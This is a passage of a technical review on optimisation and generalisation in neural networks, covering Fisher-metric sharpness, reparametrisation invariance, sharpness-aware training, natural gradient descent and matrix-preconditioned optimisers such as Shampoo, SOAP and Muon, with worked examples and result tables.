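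The width grew with the training set. At the weakest weight decay, it was 5.97 times larger with 20,000 images than with 200, so the width divided by √n fell by only 40%. A generalisation gap proportional to 1/√n would have fallen by 90%. The paper did not test whether models with larger widths have larger gaps, and it leaves comparing effective dimension with parameter count as predictors of generalisation to future work.

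## Flat minima measured with the Fisher metric

In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of forty capacity measures, a form of sharpness ranked the networks more accurately than the path norm or the Fisher-Rao norm. Many researchers believe that networks at flat minima of the training loss, where sharpness is low, generalise better. The usual measures of sharpness depend on the choice of coordinates, and several groups have used the Fisher metric to remove this dependence.

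### The claim and the objection

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced flat minima in the 1990s, defining them as large connected regions of weight space where the error stays almost constant. Weights in such a region need little precision, so a short code can describe them, and the minimum description length principle then predicts little overfitting. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with large batches tends to reach sharper minima and generalise worse than SGD with small batches.

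*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues that the common measures of flatness are largely uninformative for networks of rectified linear units. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights by α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α changes the measured flatness but not the predictions or the test loss.

The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = b · max(0, ax).

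Suppose a and b are positive, the inputs are positive with mean square 1, the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the best slope is 1. The excess loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. At these minima, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²) and eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The larger eigenvalue is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks compute the same function.

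The other definitions fail too. Within a distance of 0.1 of the weights (1, 1), the excess loss never exceeds 0.011. Within the same distance of (0.1, 10) it reaches 0.5, because a step of 0.1 can set a to zero and make the network's output zero. The volume definition instead makes every minimum infinitely flat, because the region where the loss stays within a small tolerance of its minimum is a strip along the curve ab = 1 with infinite area.

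Dinh and colleagues add that a nonlinear change of parameters can make one minimum flatter or sharper than another without changing any function in the family. They suggest measuring flatness with a metric based on changes in the network's behaviour, but warn that the symmetries make such a metric singular.

### Dividing by the Fisher matrix

Under a change of parameters the Fisher matrix G becomes AᵀGA, as in the first section, where A contains the derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. At a minimum, the Hessian H of the loss becomes AᵀHA in the same way. If G is invertible,

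(AᵀGA)⁻¹ (AᵀHA) = A⁻¹ (G⁻¹H) A,

which has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H. Its trace and determinant are therefore the same in all coordinates. Each eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss along a direction in which distance means Fisher length. The argument applies only at a minimum, because elsewhere the transformed Hessian has an extra term, the gradient times the second derivatives of the coordinate change.

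When a coin-toss model is fitted to seven heads in ten tosses, the second derivative of the training loss is 4.76 if the parameter is the probability of heads and 0.21 if it is the log-odds. The Fisher information takes the same two values, so the dependence on the parameter cancels and the ratio of the second derivative to the Fisher information is 1 in both cases.

In the two-weight network, G equals H at every minimum and has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse G† inverts G on the directions that change the predictions and is zero on the rest. The eigenvalues of G†H are therefore 1 and 0 at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

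### Carrying the metric along

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the coordinate problem to a missing metric. The trace of the Hessian H is implicitly the trace of I⁻¹H, where the identity matrix I is the metric for Euclidean distance between weights. People leave I out because multiplying by it changes nothing, and then forget to transform it when they change coordinates.

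For example, if the loss is θ² and the new parameter is ψ = 3θ, the second derivative falls from 2 to 2/9. A unit step in θ is now a step of 3 in ψ, so the metric falls from 1 to 1/9, and the ratio is still 2. The ratio stays the same for any metric transformed this way. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that the Fisher metric isn't necessary if invariance is the only requirement. Its practical advantage is that standard software transforms it correctly by default, but doesn't do so for the identity metric.

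They show the effect of the omission with a Laplace estimate of the log evidence for one trained network. The estimate was −212.7 with the original weights and −227.1 after weight normalisation, which rewrites each weight vector as a length and a direction. The network's predictions were the same in both cases, but a naive comparison would have penalised the second version by 14.4 nats.

Their argument covers changes of coordinates, which give the same point a second label. Rescaling the layers instead moves the network to another point in the same coordinates, and they leave such symmetries to future work. Transforming the identity metric along with the coordinates would still give the two-weight network a sharpness of 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The Fisher metric handles both cases because it depends on the weights only through the predictions.

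### Information-geometric sharpness

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, define their measure from the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each training example:

IGS = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢᵀ G† gᵢ.

Each gradient lies in the span of the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, so the pseudo-inverse discards no part of it, and the measure is invariant under rescaling and nonlinear changes of coordinates.

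The formula contains no second derivatives of the loss. It equals Tr(G†C), where C is the average outer product of the gradients. This is the numerator of the Takeuchi criterion with the Fisher matrix G in place of the Hessian H. Like that criterion, it is sensitive to extra noise in the labels, which the eigenvalues of G†H may not reflect.

On small networks, Jang and colleagues found that their invariant sharpness measure correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.66 for MNIST and 0.61 for CIFAR-10. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.54 for the plain Hessian trace, which is not invariant, and 0.37 and 0.23 for the Fisher-Rao norm. Their measure was therefore only modestly better than the Hessian trace, which Dinh and colleagues had discredited. One reason may be that ordinary training never produces the extremely unbalanced weights in Dinh and colleagues' counterexamples.

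They also added the measure to the training loss as a penalty. To limit the computation, they approximated the penalised loss by the loss at weights shifted slightly in the natural gradient direction. The resulting networks were more accurate than those trained with plain SGD in all seven combinations of network and data set.

### Sharpness-aware training with a Fisher ellipsoid

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues published in 2021, steers training towards flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance γ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) allows larger moves for larger weights.

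Kim, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fisher SAM*, replace the ball of radius γ with the ellipsoid δᵀGδ ≤ γ². To first order, the worst point in it is

δ = γ G⁻¹∇L / √(∇Lᵀ G⁻¹ ∇L),

so the move follows the natural gradient uphill.

Their illustration uses a Gaussian with parameters μ and σ and a loss with two minima. The flat one is at (19.85, 29.95) with a Hessian trace of 0.001, and the sharp one is at (−15.94, 13.46) with a trace of 0.006. From a starting point with large σ, SAM's fixed circle is too small and training ends at the sharp minimum, while Fisher SAM reaches the flat one. But the labels "flat" and "sharp" come from the plain Hessian. The trace of G⁻¹H, computed from their loss function, is about 0.6 at the flat minimum and 0.8 at the sharp one, so most of the sixfold difference reflects the larger σ at the flat minimum.

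The table compares test accuracies in per cent. The last column gives results for the penalty of Jang and colleagues in the first two rows and for Fisher SAM in the others.

| Source | Network and data | SGD | SAM | ASAM | Fisher method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | WideResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 95.98 | 96.70 | 97.03 | 96.57 |
| Jang and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.14 | 75.90 | 75.87 | 76.07 |
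| Kim and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 97.12 | 97.56 | 97.63 | 97.89 |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 75.52 | 76.44 | 76.32 | 76.86 |
| Kim and colleagues | PyramidNet-272, CIFAR-100 | 83.46 | 85.19 | 85.05 | 86.93 |
| Kim and colleagues | DeiT-B, extra training on ImageNet | 81.97 | 81.99 | 82.03 | 82.17 |

The sharpness-aware methods mostly differ by less than half a point. The two SGD baselines for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 differ by 2.4 points, so the training recipe matters more than the shape of the neighbourhood.

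It is also doubtful that the Fisher metric produced Fisher SAM's gains. The full matrix is too large to use, so Kim and colleagues keep only the diagonal and estimate each entry f by squaring the matching entry of the batch gradient. In the experiments they replace the inverse 1/f with 1/(1 + ηf), usually with η = 1. If a network has a million weights and a gradient of length 1, a typical f is 0.000001, so this factor is almost exactly 1 and the move is nearly the same as SAM's. They also tuned the radius for their own method but took SAM's from earlier papers. The largest gain over SAM came with PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, where their radius was ten times SAM's.

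Their theorem bounds the test loss with a complexity term of order √(k/n) for k weights and n examples, so it guarantees little when k exceeds n. *Monge SAM* (2025) develops another invariant version of SAM, partly because Fisher SAM needs a model that outputs probabilities.

### Does SGD prefer Fisher-flat minima?

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, measure sharpness by Tr(G⁻¹H) and try to show that SGD favours minima where it is small. They model SGD as a continuous random process whose noise covariance is proportional to the Fisher matrix. In their experiments, the diagonals of the noise covariance and the Fisher matrix were almost parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.98.

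The derivation has gaps. They give the long-run density of the weights as exp(−BL/η), where L is the loss, B the batch size and η the learning rate. This density satisfies their balance condition only if G is twice the identity matrix. If G equals H, the correct local solution is a Gaussian with the same width in every direction that affects the predictions, whatever the sharpness. Their expression for the probability of ending near a minimum is proportional to 1/√det H. They bring in the Fisher metric by multiplying and dividing by √det G, which they acknowledge is only an algebraic identity.

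They also derive a PAC-Bayes bound on the generalisation gap. Sharpness appears in the bound's denominator, so the bound grows as the minimum gets flatter, although the text describes the opposite.

The experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over three random seeds. The table shows results for SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. The ratio column, calculated from the reported figures, is the Fisher-based measure divided by the plain Hessian trace.

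| Data | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Hessian trace | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 485 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 499 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 499 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 429 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 468 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 484 | 76.6% |

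The Hessian trace varies by a factor of about 2,000 across these networks, but the ratio of the Fisher version to the Hessian trace stays between 429 and 499. Dividing by the estimated Fisher matrix was therefore almost the same as dividing by a constant of about 0.002. The two measures rank the networks identically, so the table does not support the claim that the Fisher version tracks generalisation in ways the Hessian trace cannot.

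On CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest sharpness was not the most accurate. In a separate comparison of learning rates, the highest rate, 0.1, gave both the lowest sharpness (95,287) and the lowest accuracy (60.9%). The paper attributes this to unstable training.

The invariance proof also does not cover the experiments, because it requires the full, invertible Fisher matrix. Ahmed and colleagues use only its diagonal and add a small damping constant to each entry. They call this estimate an empirical Fisher, although they sample the labels from the model's own predictions. They found that rescaling the layers changed the estimate, though less than it changed the Hessian trace. They attributed the change in their estimate to rescaling altering the gradients.

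In the two-weight network, the damping seems to be the cause instead. Without it, the sum of the ratios of diagonal entries is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because the change in the gradients exactly cancels the change in the Hessian. With a damping constant of 0.002, the sum falls from 2.00 at the first point to 1.83 at the second. Using only the diagonal also makes the sum change when new parameters mix the weights. With (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 as the parameters, the undamped sum over non-zero entries at (1, 1) is 1 instead of 2. Kristiadi and colleagues had described both limitations in general terms.

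### Tests on larger networks

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether invariant measures predict the test error of modern networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight is perturbed in proportion to its size. This removes the effect of rescaling without requiring a Fisher matrix. In the two-weight network, small perturbations of this kind raise the loss by the same average amount at every minimum.

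They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and evaluated sharpness on the same training points. They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least good generalisation among the flattest networks, but found neither consistently.

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the rank correlation was close to zero or negative.
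- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, sharpness did not identify the best networks on ImageNet. On shifted versions of the data, such as sketches, flatter networks did consistently worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one set of test sentences their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

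The learning rate explains the CLIP result. Higher rates led to flatter minima but also moved the weights further from the pre-trained ones, whose features work better on shifted data.

A further experiment addressed the objection that sharpness matters only near a minimum. It used 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, all with training errors of at most 1%. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers normalised the logits. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without normalisation.

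The choice of hyperparameters helps to reconcile this result with the success of sharpness in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such studies mostly vary the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which all change the amount of noise in SGD. A measure that tracks this noise predicts generalisation well when more noise helps, and fails when something else separates good networks from bad ones.

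Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, they proved that flatness implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks did not generalise, but sharpness-minimising algorithms sometimes still found networks that did.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks often ended in sharper minima, by the Fisher-Rao norm and another rescaling-invariant measure, but still generalised better. Even SAM often increased sharpness. Among the networks without regularisation, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps, but this pattern disappeared in those trained with augmentation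 and SAM. Part of the evidence is indirect, because the Fisher-Rao norm measures the length of the weight vector rather than the curvature of the loss. They left out the measure of Jang and colleagues because it required too much computation for these networks. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new measure correlates strongly with generalisation.

### Why invariance is not enough

Two weight settings that give the same predictions have the same test loss. If a measure gives them different values, no formula can convert it into the test loss, so a reliable predictor must be invariant to weight changes that preserve the predictions. This is a weak requirement, since even a constant satisfies it.

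When the loss Hessian H equals the Fisher matrix G, Tr(G†H) is the rank of G. This happens in softmax regression on fixed inputs, whatever the labels, and in a regression network that fits its training data exactly. For softmax regression on MNIST digits, the rank is at most 7,056, and correct and random labels can give the same value.

Invariant measures can also disagree with one another. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, the average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients and the worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute coefficient. Multiplying every uᵢ by a constant and dividing every vᵢ by it changes neither measure. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½.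 The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second by the worst-case measure.

The derivation assumes uncorrelated features, which cannot hold exactly when there are fewer cases than features. They therefore also trained 200 such models on a problem with 200 features, 90% of which had no effect. The average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss, but the worst-case measure could rank the models in the opposite order. They argue that the worst-case measure would suit a problem where every feature matters a little. Choosing between the two measures therefore requires knowing the true coefficients, which cannot be determined from the geometry around a minimum.

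## Natural gradient training and test error

Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric to measure the length of each training step. Amari (1998) analysed the method in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*. It often needs fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent, but its effect on test loss depends on the data and on the method used to estimate the Fisher matrix.

### Steepest descent under a fixed KL step

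Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient ∇L of the training loss. This is the direction of steepest descent if straight-line distance between parameter lists measures the length of a step, so the direction changes with the coordinates. Amari instead fixes the KL divergence between the old and the new distribution. For a small step δ, the problem is to minimise

L(θ) + ∇Lᵀδ subject to ½ δᵀGδ = ε,

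where G is the Fisher matrix. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the derivative is zero when ∇L + μGδ = 0, which gives

δ = −(1/μ) G⁻¹∇L.

The vector G⁻¹∇L is the natural gradient.

Suppose we estimate a coin's probability of heads, p, from seven heads in ten tosses, starting from p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is −0.8 with respect to p and −0.2 with respect to the log-odds, so one ordinary gradient step moves p to 0.580 if we train p and to 0.505 if we train the log-odds. The natural gradient divides these gradients by the Fisher informations, 4 and 0.25, and one step moves p to 0.520 in both cases.

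The agreement holds only for small steps. At a learning rate of 1, one natural gradient step in p reaches the best fit, 0.7, while one step in log-odds reaches 0.690. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* adds that steepest descent in distribution space gives no obvious reason for a natural step to reduce the loss more than an ordinary one. It instead explains the method's speed by treating the Fisher matrix as an approximation to the Hessian. The method then resembles Newton's method and likewise needs damping, usually a constant added to the matrix, to stay stable.

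Ordinary gradient flow can reduce training loss faster than the natural gradient, depending on the coordinates. Close to the best fit, p = 0.7, the excess training loss shrinks as exp(−9.5t) under gradient flow in p, exp(−0.42t) in log-odds and exp(−2t) with the natural gradient. *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence* (2025) proves this ordering for the two standard coordinate systems of an exponential family. Rescaling the coordinates changes the two ordinary rates but not the natural gradient rate.

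### Learning from each example once

Amari's main result concerns online learning, in which each example arrives once and the learner cannot store it. He proved that natural gradient steps with learning rate 1/t at the t-th example are asymptotically as accurate as fitting all the examples together by maximum likelihood. The coin shows why. In p, the natural gradient after a toss x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) is p − x, so the update is

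p ← p − (p − x)/t,

which is the formula for a running average. After n tosses the estimate is the share of heads, whose variance meets the Cramér-Rao bound.

Here, learning faster means predicting new data better, because every example is new when the learner receives it. The natural gradient has less advantage over ordinary methods than the theorem suggests. For convex quadratic losses, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* shows that stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate reaches the same asymptotic speed if its parameters are averaged over time. The natural gradient can still help early in training, when the starting point matters.

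With a fixed training set that the learner passes over many times, the theorem no longer applies.

### Which zero-loss solution training reaches

An over-parameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, so many parameter settings have zero training loss. These settings can give different predictions on new inputs, and the metric used to compute the gradient determines which one training reaches.

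Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the features are independent with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, and the only training case has x = (2, 1) and y = 5. All weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it. The gradient is always parallel to x, so gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 1). Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, diag(4, 1), so it ends at (1.25, 2.5).

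Gradient descent finds the exact fit whose weights have the smallest squared length, which is 5 here, compared with 7.8 for the natural gradient solution. The natural gradient finds the exact fit with the smallest average squared prediction on new inputs, which is 12.5, compared with 17 for gradient descent. For linear regression in general, if each step multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix P, called a preconditioner, training from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest wᵀP⁻¹w.

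If the true weights are (2.5, 0), the squared test error is 2 for gradient descent and 12.5 for the natural gradient. If they are (0, 5), the errors are 32 and 12.5, respectively. Gradient descent does better when the target depends on the feature that varies most.

The Fisher matrix in this example averages over all possible inputs. Most software averages over the training inputs instead, which changes the result. With the pseudo-inverse of that matrix, every step stays within the span of the training inputs, so training reaches the same solution as gradient descent along a different path. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) call the two matrices the population Fisher and the sample Fisher in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* One can estimate the population Fisher from extra unlabelled inputs.

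### Bias and variance in regression

Amari and colleagues calculated the test error of these solutions for linear regression with n cases and d > n features, in the limit where both grow at a fixed ratio. The error consists of variance, which comes from fitting noise in the labels, and bias, which would remain if the labels had no noise.

Their variance formula has a simple form. Let τᵢ be the variance of the i-th feature after preconditioning, and let aᵢ = τᵢ/(τᵢ + κ), with κ chosen so that the aᵢ add up to n. These terms have the same form as those in MacKay's count. For label noise of variance σ², the variance part is

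σ² S/(n − S), where S = Σᵢ aᵢ².

Since the sum of the aᵢ is fixed, S is smallest when they are all equal. The natural gradient makes every τᵢ equal to 1, so its variance, σ²n/(d − n), is the lowest of any preconditioner in the class considered.

The preconditioner that minimises the bias is the covariance matrix of the true weights. If all the true weights have about the same size, this matrix is the identity, and gradient descent has lower bias than natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent has lower bias when the target depends mainly on features that vary little.

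The table applies their formulas to d = 2n, where half the features have 20 times the variance of the other half. The target has variance 1. In the "misaligned" case, the variance of each true weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its feature. The middle row uses the inverse square root of the Fisher matrix as the preconditioner.

| Preconditioner | Bias, equal true weights | Bias, misaligned | Variance, per unit of noise variance |
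|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient descent) | 0.21 | 1.17 | 2.35 |
| Inverse square root of Fisher | 0.28 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| Inverse Fisher (natural gradient) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With equal true weights, the natural gradient has a lower total error than gradient descent only if the noise variance exceeds 0.21. At a variance of 0.21, both methods have a total error of 0.71, and the square-root method has 0.55. In the misaligned case, gradient descent has a larger bias than a model that always predicts zero, whose error is 1.

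A misspecified model, one that cannot represent the target, behaves much as if the labels were noisier, so misspecification also favours the natural gradient. Early stopping favours gradient descent, because variance grows steadily during training and gradient descent would otherwise accumulate more of it. The best preconditioner thus depends on the unknown target. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of solutions. The lowest achievable error in their analysis depends on the noise, the feature variances, the ratio of parameters to cases and the distribution of the true parameters.

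Amari and colleagues tested these predictions on two-layer networks trained to imitate other networks' outputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the population Fisher from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. As they added label noise, used a more complex target network or made the target less aligned with the data, the natural gradient went from a higher test error than gradient descent to a lower one. With fewer unlabelled images, its test error moved towards that of gradient descent. The student networks were small and trained on all their examples at once, so the experiment supports the predicted trends but doesn't show how large the effects would be in large models.

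### A local bound on the gap

*The Information Geometry of Local Generalization Dynamics* (Athanasakos, 2026) gives a more general argument for the natural gradient. Athanasakos treats each training update as a small perturbation and approximates information-theoretic quantities by squared Euclidean lengths, a technique called Euclidean information theory. The expected squared length of the perturbation, which he calls the local generalisation cost, then bounds the change in the generalisation gap. He proves that this bound is the first-order approximation of older bounds covering all of training, and that the best update direction is the natural gradient, as in Amari's derivation.

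Such a bound is sensitive to the step size. Suppose a learner sees n tosses of a fair coin, starts at p = 0.5 and takes one natural gradient step with a small learning rate η. The expected gap rises by η/n, but the expected squared Fisher length of the step is η²/n. A bound in terms of the squared length must therefore include a factor of at least 1/η or take a square root.

His experiments support the bound, which closely follows the training dynamics. But an update with the smallest guaranteed increase in the gap need not lead to the lowest test loss. In the regression with clean labels and equal true weights, the natural gradient has more than twice the test error of gradient descent.

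### Exact natural gradients in deep networks

The exact natural gradient takes too much computation for most deep networks, so researchers approximate it, and poor results might come from the approximation. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using reversible networks, whose layers are invertible. In these networks, the exact Gauss-Newton update, which equals the natural gradient for squared loss, takes about as much computation as gradient descent.

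They trained networks with up to 147 million parameters on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With small batches, the exact method fitted each batch too closely. Progress soon stalled even on the full training set, and test results were worse than with ordinary optimisers. The tangent kernel hardly changed during training, so the networks kept roughly the internal features they had at the start.

This is consistent with the regression results, because these experiments computed the Fisher matrix from the current batch. That is an extreme case of the sample Fisher, and only the population Fisher gives the lower variance. Buffelli and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that Gauss-Newton methods generalise well only with damping or a small learning rate, both of which reduce the methods' speed.

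### From Kronecker factors to Muon

Practical methods approximate the Fisher matrix one layer at a time. For a single example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is g aᵀ, where a is the list of inputs to the layer and g is the gradient with respect to its outputs. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015, replaces this average of products by a product of averages, A = E[aaᵀ] and B = E[ggᵀ]. The natural gradient for the layer is then

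B⁻¹ (∇W) A⁻¹,

where ∇W is the gradient of the weight matrix. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries and the two factors have two million. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, measured how far real gradients depart from this assumption and found a violation of 15–20%, with a negligible effect on the update. Amari and colleagues suggest that such approximations may be closer to the population Fisher than the exact matrix on a finite sample, because they have far fewer numbers to estimate.

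Newer optimisers keep the matrix structure but move further from the natural gradient. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, describe several of them as approximations to dividing the gradient by E[ggᵀ]^(1/2), where g is now the gradient of all the weights. This is the square root of an empirical Fisher matrix. Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, keeps only the diagonal. Shampoo uses Kronecker factors and updates a layer with gradient matrix M by

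E[MMᵀ]^(−1/4) M E[MᵀM]^(−1/4).

SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of Shampoo's factors and applies Adam there.

The square root removes the invariance. If we replace a weight θ by ψ = 3θ, the natural gradient step in ψ is three times as large as the step in θ, so the model moves by the same amount. The square-root step is the same size in ψ as in θ, so the model moves only a third as far.

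Muon also drops the averages from Shampoo's formula, which then gives the gradient matrix with every non-zero singular value set to 1. For example, a gradient of diag(10, 0.1) becomes diag(1, 1). The result is the steepest descent direction when a step's length is its largest singular value. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) derives Muon from Shampoo and SOAP under simplifying assumptions. Apart from momentum, a running average of past gradients, Muon stores no gradient statistics, so it has no estimate of the Fisher matrix. Its geometry comes from the weight matrices rather than from the predicted distributions.

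### Speed and test loss in language models

Frans and colleagues trained a language model with 162 million parameters for 10,000 steps and tuned the learning rate and three other settings separately for each optimiser. The table gives the loss on held-out text in nats, the steps needed to reach Adam's final loss as a share of Adam's steps, and the relative time per step. The numbers after Shampoo and SOAP are how often they recomputed their matrices.

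| Optimiser | Validation loss | Steps to match Adam | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.982 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 80–83% | 1.07 |
| Shampoo, every 10 steps | 2.963 | 80–83% | 3.2 |
| SOAP, every 100 steps | 2.946 | 71–74% | 1.2 |
| SOAP, every 10 steps | 2.939 | 66–68% | 3.1 |

Muon and the version of SOAP that uses less compute reach Adam's loss in about 87% of Adam's time. The best version of SOAP takes about twice as long as Adam.

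SOAP had a lower loss than Muon, even though Muon equalised the singular values of its updates more precisely. Frans and colleagues attribute the difference to variance adaptation, the part of the update that still uses Fisher-like statistics. Variance adaptation shrinks steps where the gradient has a large mean square, and adding it to Muon improved Muon too.

Language models usually see each piece of text about once during pretraining, which is close to Amari's online setting. A faster optimiser therefore has a lower test loss at any fixed number of steps, so the lower losses do not show that these optimisers generalise better. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) reports test losses for models of several sizes.

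| Optimiser | 50 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.695 | 2.961 | 2.744 | 2.627 |
| Muon | 3.632 | 2.915 | 2.719 | 2.612 |
| Shampoo | 3.648 | 2.959 | 2.741 | 2.622 |
| SOAP | 3.589 | 2.916 | 2.754 | – |

AdamW is Adam with modified weight decay. Muon's advantage over AdamW falls from 0.063 to 0.015 nats as the models grow, and SOAP goes from the best result to the worst of these four.

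An optimiser's speed is easier to distinguish from its final result when training on a fixed set of images. In an image-colouring task, *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) found that Shampoo converged fastest but ended with a validation error of 0.0035, compared with 0.0029 for Adam and SOAP. In learned image compression, *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) found that SOAP trained faster than Adam and reached a better final result.

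### Different optimisers, different solutions

Optimisers can also learn different classifiers when they fit the training data equally well. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, with a decaying learning rate, Adam and Muon both tend to maximise the margin by which a classifier separates its training examples, but relative to different measures of the weights' size. As in the regression example, the solution depends on how size is measured.

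*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon on a two-layer linear network with small initial weights. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. The simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, which is faster, but the network no longer passes through simple solutions on the way to complex ones.

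In one test of this effect, each MNIST training digit had an added pixel whose position gave away the label. On digits without the pixel, plain SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. In another task, a network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats but saw only 14 of the 49 pairs in training. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted the 14 pairs perfectly. The SGD network also solved the other 35, whereas the simplified Muon network had only memorised the 14.

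The newer methods do better on some other tasks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam gave higher accuracy than SGD on several data sets with misleading correlations. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and they represented the images in fewer dimensions. But in the translation task, networks trained with the simplified Muon used more dimensions than those trained with SGD. Matrix preconditioning therefore does not consistently make solutions simpler or more complex.

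Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, show that changing only the data can reverse the ranking of gradient descent and the simplified Muon. Their inputs are matrices that combine a signal shared by all examples of a class with a "shortcut", a random component unique to each example that allows memorisation. In one simulation, each of the 100 training labels was wrong with probability 0.45. When all the shortcuts shared one direction, the simplified Muon classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent was close to chance. When the shortcuts pointed in different directions, gradient descent did much better than the simplified Muon. Both methods fitted every label, including the wrong ones, after the first step. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi also prove that stopping the simplified Muon after that step can give a lower test error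 than training it to the end.
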